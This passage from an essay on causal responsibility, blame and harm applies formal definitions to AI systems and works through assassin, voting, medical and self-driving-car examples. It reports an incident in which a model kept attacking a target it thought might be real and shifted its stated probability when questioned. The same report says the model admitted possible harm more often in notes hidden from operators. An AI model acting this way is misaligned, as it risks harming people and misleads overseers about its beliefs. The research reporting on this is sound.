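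A simpler option would be to follow Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner and replace the system's probabilities with better ones. The formula would stay the same, but someone would have to decide which probabilities the system should have had. Anthropic's experiment suggests one standard, which is what the same model concludes from the same evidence when it sees each piece separately. The system is capable of meeting this standard, but evidence seen in isolation may lack context that the model needs to interpret it.

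### Finding out what a system believes

Definition 10 as it stands requires the system's own probabilities, whichever ones one prefers. The easiest way to get them from a language model is to ask. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, tested how far one can trust the answers. They asked models for the probability that a patient had a condition and separately asked for a diagnosis. If the stated probability reflected all the model's information, the diagnosis would not help predict whether the patient actually had the condition, but it did help for every model and dataset. Taking the diagnosis into account reduced the average prediction error by about 15 per cent for Llama 4 Scout, but only by about 5 per cent for GPT-5 with high reasoning effort. The tests cannot rule out that a sophisticated model deliberately misreports its beliefs.

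Later results for the best models are more encouraging. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 differently worded questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening for kidney disease, the party game Werewolf and the results of social science experiments. They then inferred a single number for each case, which they interpreted as the model's degree of belief, and used it to predict answers they had held back. This worked well for the most capable models. For the best one, a single probability that the model stated had over 90 per cent of the predictive power of the number inferred from its other answers.

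These were single decisions about a yes-or-no question, and regulators will mostly want to judge longer sequences of actions. Even in these simple cases, the models' beliefs depended on how they had reasoned. When Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, the reasoning in each run explained about half of the variation in the models' stated probabilities. An investigator who questions a fresh copy of a system after an accident may therefore find a different belief from the one the system held before it acted.

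In games with hidden information, *Instrumenting Failure* (2026) found a much weaker connection between beliefs and actions. The stated beliefs of three models were far from the correct probabilities. Where the models' actions responded to the state of the game, the actions of Qwen and Mistral matched their stated beliefs somewhat more often than chance, but OLMo's did not. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also looked inside its models as they moved through simple grid worlds. Information about the state of the world and the value of each action was often more reliably present inside the models than their behaviour showed. Definition 10 does not require a belief to guide the action, so this information might count against a system that did not act on it, if it amounts to a belief.

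The incidents show how hard this becomes in a long task. When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 how likely it was that its target was real, the model answered 5 per cent. Asked why it was continuing despite that chance, it lowered the figure to 1 or 2 per cent at most. It also acknowledged possible harm about twice as often when the question came as a private note that the operators would not read. Tools for interpreting the model's internal activity gave weak evidence that it was less certain than it claimed, but these tools can produce false explanations. In July 2026 Anthropic said the models appeared to believe their targets were simulated. By September it regretted making such strong claims based only on what the models had said.

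These uncertainties matter a great deal for the degree of responsibility, but they may not affect whether the first clause is satisfied. Every figure that Mythos 5 gave was above zero or could have been, and any probability above zero is enough to satisfy that clause if stopping would have been harmless.

None of these studies recovers a causal model from a system. Okcu and colleagues come closest, but they estimate beliefs about a small grid and the values of possible moves, which is far from a causal model's set of equations. An investigator can often apply the first clause without a causal model. In the incidents, for example, the investigator can supply the obvious link between attacking a real system and harming someone. The second clause requires a causal model, because whether an action CNESS-causes an outcome depends on the paths between them. An investigator could ask a language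 model how likely its action is to cause the outcome, but the answer may rest on a notion of causation other than CNESS.

### Estimating the second clause from data

Watson and Beckers (2026), in *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models*, offer a way to estimate some causal probabilities without knowing the full model. For one action and one outcome, each with two possible values, they combine observational and experimental data to calculate upper and lower limits on quantities such as the *probability of necessity*, which is the chance that the outcome would not have happened without the action, given that both occurred. Extra assumptions can narrow these limits. In a partly simulated example about education and income, they reduced the gap between the limits for this probability from 0.344 to 0.069.

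This could help with the causal condition, because an action is a CNESS cause of any outcome that would not have happened without it. A high lower limit therefore makes causation likely. But the method needs data on many similar cases, which a regulator won't have for an unusual accident. It also estimates how the world works, whereas the epistemic condition concerns what the system believed.

Even a system that used these methods to form its own beliefs could not settle the second clause with them. Let b be the probability that the outcome would occur if the agent acted and would not occur if it refrained, and let h be the probability of the reverse. Then:

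b − h = Pr(O = o | act) − Pr(O = o | refrain)

The second clause applies only when the two probabilities on the right are equal, so b and h must be equal too. Cases in which the agent's choice decides the outcome therefore cancel out, so any difference in the probability of causing the outcome must come from cases in which the outcome would have happened either way. The quantities that Watson and Beckers estimate do not distinguish causes from non-causes in those cases. For a member of the firing squad, b and h are both 0, although firing is certain to cause the death and holding fire is certain not to.

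## How is responsibility measured, and how does it relate to blame and harm?

Definition 10 only separates agents who are responsible from agents who are not, but most people think responsibility comes in degrees. Beckers therefore adds Definition 11, which uses the probabilities in the epistemic condition to calculate a degree of responsibility.

### The formula and its weight

An agent that is not responsible under Definition 10 has degree 0. For an agent that is, one first picks a comparison action, a″. Among the actions that make the outcome least likely, a″ is one that is least likely to cause it. The *degree of responsibility* for doing a is then:

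d = P(a) − P(a″) + α · max(0, C(a) − C(a″))

P and C are the same probabilities as in Definition 10, of the outcome and of causing it.

The first difference is how far the action raised the probability of the outcome, which philosophers call the Eells measure of causal strength. The second is how far the action raised the probability of causing the outcome, which Beckers believes is a new measure. The weight α sets how much the second difference counts relative to the first, and Beckers does not choose a value for it. The degree of responsibility can be as high as 1 + α.

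In the Bombing example, the first difference for Assassin 2 is 0.4. The second is negative, so it doesn't count, and his degree of responsibility is 0.4. A member of the firing squad who is certain that the others will kill the prisoner has a first difference of 0 and a second of 1, so his degree is α.

These cases show that α must be above zero, because otherwise the squad member would be responsible to degree 0. But if α is above 0.4, the squad member is more responsible than Assassin 2, whose switch decided whether the bomb exploded. Beckers's principle that preventing the outcome comes first therefore applies to the choice of a″ but not to the sum. No fixed positive α is small enough to preserve that priority in every case, because the first difference can be arbitrarily small.

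### A reliable and a hesitant assassin

Beckers illustrates the formula with a variant of the two simultaneous snipers. One is reliable and the other almost never shoots, but this time both shoot, and either bullet is enough to kill. Suppose the reliable sniper gave the hesitant one a 10 per cent chance of shooting, and the hesitant sniper gave the reliable one a 90 per cent chance. By their own estimates, the reliable sniper's shot raised the probability of death from 0.1 to 1, while the hesitant sniper's shot raised it only from 0.9 to 1. Both were certain that shooting would cause the death and that not shooting would not cause it.

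If the victim dies only when both bullets hit, the order reverses, because each shot matters only if the other assassin fires too. The reliable assassin's shot raises both probabilities from 0 to 0.1, and the hesitant assassin's shot raises both from 0 to 0.9.

| | Reliable assassin | Hesitant assassin |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the other shoots | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Degree if either shot kills | 0.9 + α | 0.1 + α |
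| Degree if both shots are needed | 0.1(1 + α) | 0.9(1 + α) |

Beckers finds support for this in a psychology paper, Kirfel and Lagnado's *Causal judgments about atypical actions are influenced by agents' epistemic states* (2021). As he describes their results, people hold the agent who acts as usual more responsible when either action is enough for the outcome, and the agent who acts out of character more responsible when both are needed. He says his formula explains both patterns, whereas Kirfel and Lagnado have trouble explaining the first.

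However, Kirfel and Lagnado write about judgments of causation, not responsibility. They argue that people see the atypical agent as more of a cause because of what that agent knew, not because the action was unusual. Beckers, by contrast, keeps causation separate from belief. CNESS causation is all or nothing, so the two assassins are equally causes of the death whatever they expected. Kirfel and Lagnado's explanation would help Beckers if people are using the word "cause" to express responsibility, but not if they think that causation itself depends partly on beliefs.

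Other experiments leave this open. An earlier conference paper, *I know what you did last summer (and how often)*, tested the same hypothesis, again on judgments of causation. Kirfel and Phillips (2022), in *The Pervasive Impact of Ignorance*, replicated and extended twelve studies of how breaking a norm affects judgments about an agent's freedom, intentions and causal role, among other things. People tend to see someone who breaks a norm as more of a cause of the result, unless that person did not know they were breaking it. This supports having some epistemic condition, but it does not test Beckers's formula.

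The table suggests a better test, in which researchers could ask people to rate responsibility in both scenarios and estimate the α that best fits ordinary judgment. When both shots are needed, the hesitant assassin is nine times as responsible as the other, whatever α is. When either shot is enough, the ratio depends on α, falling from nearly 9 to 1 when α is tiny to 1.9 to 1.1 when α is 1.

### Votes and blank cartridges

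An older measure, from Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), is based on how many other things would have had to be different for the outcome to depend on the action. If the smallest such number is k, the degree of responsibility is 1/(k + 1). If the action was not a cause, the degree is 0. Beckers's 2023 paper does not cite this work, but HK discuss it and represent beliefs in a similar way.

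If a candidate wins an eleven-voter election 11–0, five other voters would have had to switch sides before any one vote became decisive, so each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/6. The next table compares this with Beckers's degree for supporters of the winner who were certain how everyone else would vote.

| Result | Chockler and Halpern | Beckers |
|---|---|---|
| 11–0 | 1/6 | α |
| 7–4 | 1/2 | α |
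| 6–5 | 1 | 1 + α |

On Beckers's measure, a winning vote that was not decisive counts for only α, however close the result was. The margin affects the voter's degree of responsibility only as far as the voter foresaw it. Suppose a voter thinks each of the other ten voters will toss a coin to decide. The chance of a 5–5 split, which would make this vote decisive, is about 0.25, and the chance that the vote will help cause a win is about 0.62. If the candidate wins, the voter's degree of responsibility is about 0.25 + 0.62α, whether the result is 6–5 or 11–0.

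Chockler and Halpern take beliefs into account in a second measure, the *degree of blame*. It is the agent's expected degree of responsibility over the situations the agent considered possible before acting. For the voter who expects coin tosses, the degree of blame is about 0.40. Chockler and Halpern do not offer either measure as a full account of moral responsibility, because both ignore intentions and the alternatives open to the agent.

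The two approaches differ most over a firing squad in which only one of ten marksmen has a live round and nobody knows who. All ten fire, and the prisoner dies. Chockler and Halpern assign a degree of responsibility of 1 to the man with the live round and 0 to the others, but they assign every man a degree of blame of 1/10 if each thought he had a one-in-ten chance of having the live round. For Beckers, the other nine did not cause the death and are not responsible for it. The man with the live round believed that firing raised the probability of death from 0.9 to 1 and the probability of his causing it from 0 to 0.1, so his degree of responsibility is 0.1(1 + α).

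All ten men did the same thing with the same beliefs, so only luck separates the tenth from the rest. Beckers can still criticise the other nine for firing. He writes that the slower assassin's act is blameworthy, although that assassin is not responsible for the death. But his 2023 paper has no measure of how blameworthy an act is.

The role of luck also creates a problem for a system that uses the measure to make decisions. The system does not know before it acts whether it will cause the outcome, so a programmer might have it minimise its *expected* degree of responsibility, but this counts the risk twice. If an action has probability p of causing a death that would not otherwise occur, the degree is p(1 + α) if the death occurs and 0 if it does not, so the expected degree is p²(1 + α). A hundred actions with a 1 per cent risk each will kill one person on average, but their total expected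 responsibility is only a hundredth of that for one certain killing. The programmer can avoid this by having the system minimise the formula without the causal condition, and applying that condition only in judgments made afterwards. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner likewise expect autonomous agents to rely mainly on blameworthiness, which in their account depends only on what holds before the action.

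*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) splits a fixed amount of responsibility among the agents involved, which none of the measures above does. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages how much each agent adds to every possible group of the others. In one example, two self-driving vehicles fail to brake on a snowy road and collide. The vehicle that would have had an 80 per cent chance of stopping if it had braked gets 0.64, and the one that would have had a 40 per cent chance gets 0.24. These add up to 0.88, the amount by which the two vehicles together could have lowered the probability of a crash.

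### What it would have cost to act otherwise

Suppose that Bob could have saved Tom only by giving up his own life, and did nothing. Bob knew that Tom would then certainly die. Beckers's formula gives him the maximum degree, 1 + α, the same as if he had shot a man who would otherwise have lived. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, whose example this is, think that people would not normally blame Bob. Their degree of blameworthiness for doing a instead of a′ therefore includes the expected costs of the two actions, c(a) and c(a′):

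max(0, P(a) − P(a′)) · (N − max(0, c(a′) − c(a))) / N

The first factor is the rise in the outcome's probability. The second lowers the result if the alternative would have cost more. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and a larger N gives costs less weight. If saving Tom costs 100 and doing nothing costs 0, Bob's degree is about 0.09 when N is 110 but 0.9 when N is 1,000. Like α, N has no fixed value, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner accept that choosing it is partly subjective.

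An agent's overall degree of responsibility is the highest degree given by any alternative action. If Bob could also have called for help, with no downside and a 50 per cent chance of saving Tom, his degree would be at least 0.5 whatever N was. Beckers compares what Bob did only with the action that was best for Tom, even if that action would have killed Bob. He leaves such downsides to a theory of blame, but until he has one, a designer who wants a system to weigh its own responsibility against other goals has to account for them separately.

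### Harm

Beckers suggests that an AI system could try to avoid responsibility specifically for *harmful* outcomes. He had already defined harm with two colleagues. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, assign each outcome a utility, usually its value to the person affected, and compare it with a *default utility*. An action harms someone if:

1. the utility of the actual outcome is below the default; and
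2. the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

The second condition makes causation contrastive because it names both an alternative action and an alternative outcome. The authors test it with a version of HP causation in which the alternative action must produce that particular better outcome, again with other variables held fixed.

The default separates harming people from failing to benefit them. A customer who leaves no tip harms a waiter in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but not in a European country where nobody expects one. The authors give no general rule for choosing the default. They see this flexibility as an advantage, because it lets people who disagree about whether there was harm see that they disagree about the default.

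In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern also measure how much harm an action caused. For an actual outcome o and a better outcome o′ that satisfies the causal part of the definition, the amount is:

max(0, min(default, u(o′)) − u(o))

Here u is the utility of an outcome. If several contrasts qualify, the largest amount counts. When the situation is uncertain, one can weight the amounts by their probabilities. One can also adjust these probabilities, because people sometimes exaggerate small risks and sometimes ignore them.

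Minimising expected harm and maximising expected utility can favour different choices. Suppose medication keeps a patient stable (utility 0.5), while surgery offers a 90 per cent chance of a full cure (utility 1) and a 10 per cent risk of death (utility 0). Surgery has the higher expected utility, 0.9. If the default utility is 1, surgery also has the lower expected harm, 0.1 against 0.5. But if the patient is used to the medication and the default is 0.5, the medication does no harm and surgery has an expected harm of 0.05.

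Another medical example shows how harm and responsibility are related. Half of the patients with a certain disease die if untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. Either way 20 per cent die, yet doctors prefer Treatment 1. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) explain this preference by comparing each treatment with no treatment. By that measure, Treatment 1 harms nobody, and Treatment 2 harms the 10 per cent who would have recovered without it.

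Beckers and colleagues compare all the options and take a cure as the default. On this approach, Treatment 2 harms the 20 per cent of patients it kills. Treatment 1 harms 16 per cent, because four fifths of the patients who die under it would have survived under Treatment 2. *Counterfactual harm* criticises this approach for measuring every action against the best one available in each case, even when people want to know who would have lived without treatment. Beckers and colleagues object to making no treatment the default, because a doctor who treated nobody would then harm nobody.

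Definition 10 also favours Treatment 1. CNESS gives the same figures of 16 and 20 per cent in a model where the disease kills only if the treatment has not already done so. Since the probability of death is the same for both treatments, the result depends on the second clause. A doctor who chooses Treatment 2 and whose patient dies is responsible to degree 0.04α, while a doctor who chooses Treatment 1 is not responsible.

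### The car and the fence

In the main example of *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, an autonomous car detects a stationary car ahead on a highway. The system allows its driver, also called Bob, 10 seconds to react to an alert, but the collision is only 8 seconds away. The autonomous car steers into the safety fence, which injures Bob. If it had done nothing, the collision would have injured him much more severely. The utilities are 1 for no injury, 0.5 for the fence and 0 for the collision.

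With a default of 1, the car harmed Bob, because he ended up below the default and would have been unhurt if the car had done nothing and there had still been no collision. The amount of harm is 0.5. But the car did not *strictly* harm him, because strict harm also requires that the alternative would not actually have left him worse off. The manufacturer can therefore argue that the harm was justified. Bob replies that the car should have alerted him, because he could have swerved around the obstacle. If he is right and the model includes alerting him as an option, the car strictly harmed him.

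Responsibility depends on what the system believed. If the car was certain that Bob would be too slow, its degree of responsibility also depends on how one describes the outcome. Steering into the fence raised the probability of a *mild* injury from 0 to 1, so the car is responsible for that injury to degree 1 + α, even though it could have avoided it only by letting Bob suffer a severe one. If the outcome is simply that Bob is injured, its probability was 1 whatever the car did. Steering still caused the injury and doing nothing would not have caused it, for the same reason as with the faster assassin, so the degree is only α.

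Adding utilities fills this gap, because they rank the fence above the collision. The definition of harm does not depend on the system's beliefs. If Bob could have avoided the obstacle but the system was certain that he could not, it strictly harmed him, yet its degree of responsibility for his injury is still α. If the system had instead believed that an alert had a 30 per cent chance of preventing any injury, the first difference in its degree of responsibility would be 0.3, even if Bob was in fact too slow. If the manufacturer did not let the system alert drivers so late, the failure to alert Bob is a question of the manufacturer's responsibility.

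Beckers and colleagues write that most of their analysis of harm would work with other definitions of causation. But replacing HP with CNESS in this example would require a separate rule for choosing the contrasting outcome, or a variable that records only whether Bob is injured. This is because HP gives the better outcome by holding fixed that there was no collision, while CNESS holds nothing fixed in this way, and the actual result of the car doing nothing would have been worse.

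### Towards a theory of blame

In 2023 Beckers left it to future work to define blame and praise by combining responsibility with harm and benefit, and possibly intention. He does not seem to have done so since. The expanded 2026 version of *Quantifying Harm* still describes a theory joining harm and blame as worth developing, and the publication list on his *Talks* page, which runs to 2025, includes no paper on the subject.

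The simplest measure of blame would multiply the degree of responsibility by the amount of harm. For Bob's mild injury this gives 0.5(1 + α), which is a lot of blame for a car that chose what it believed was its best option. Counting only strict harm would remove this blame if Bob was too slow to avoid the obstacle, but not if he could have avoided it, even though the car believed the same thing in both cases. A theory of blame would therefore have to compare the harm from each option using the system's own probabilities, or more accurate ones if the system should have known more.
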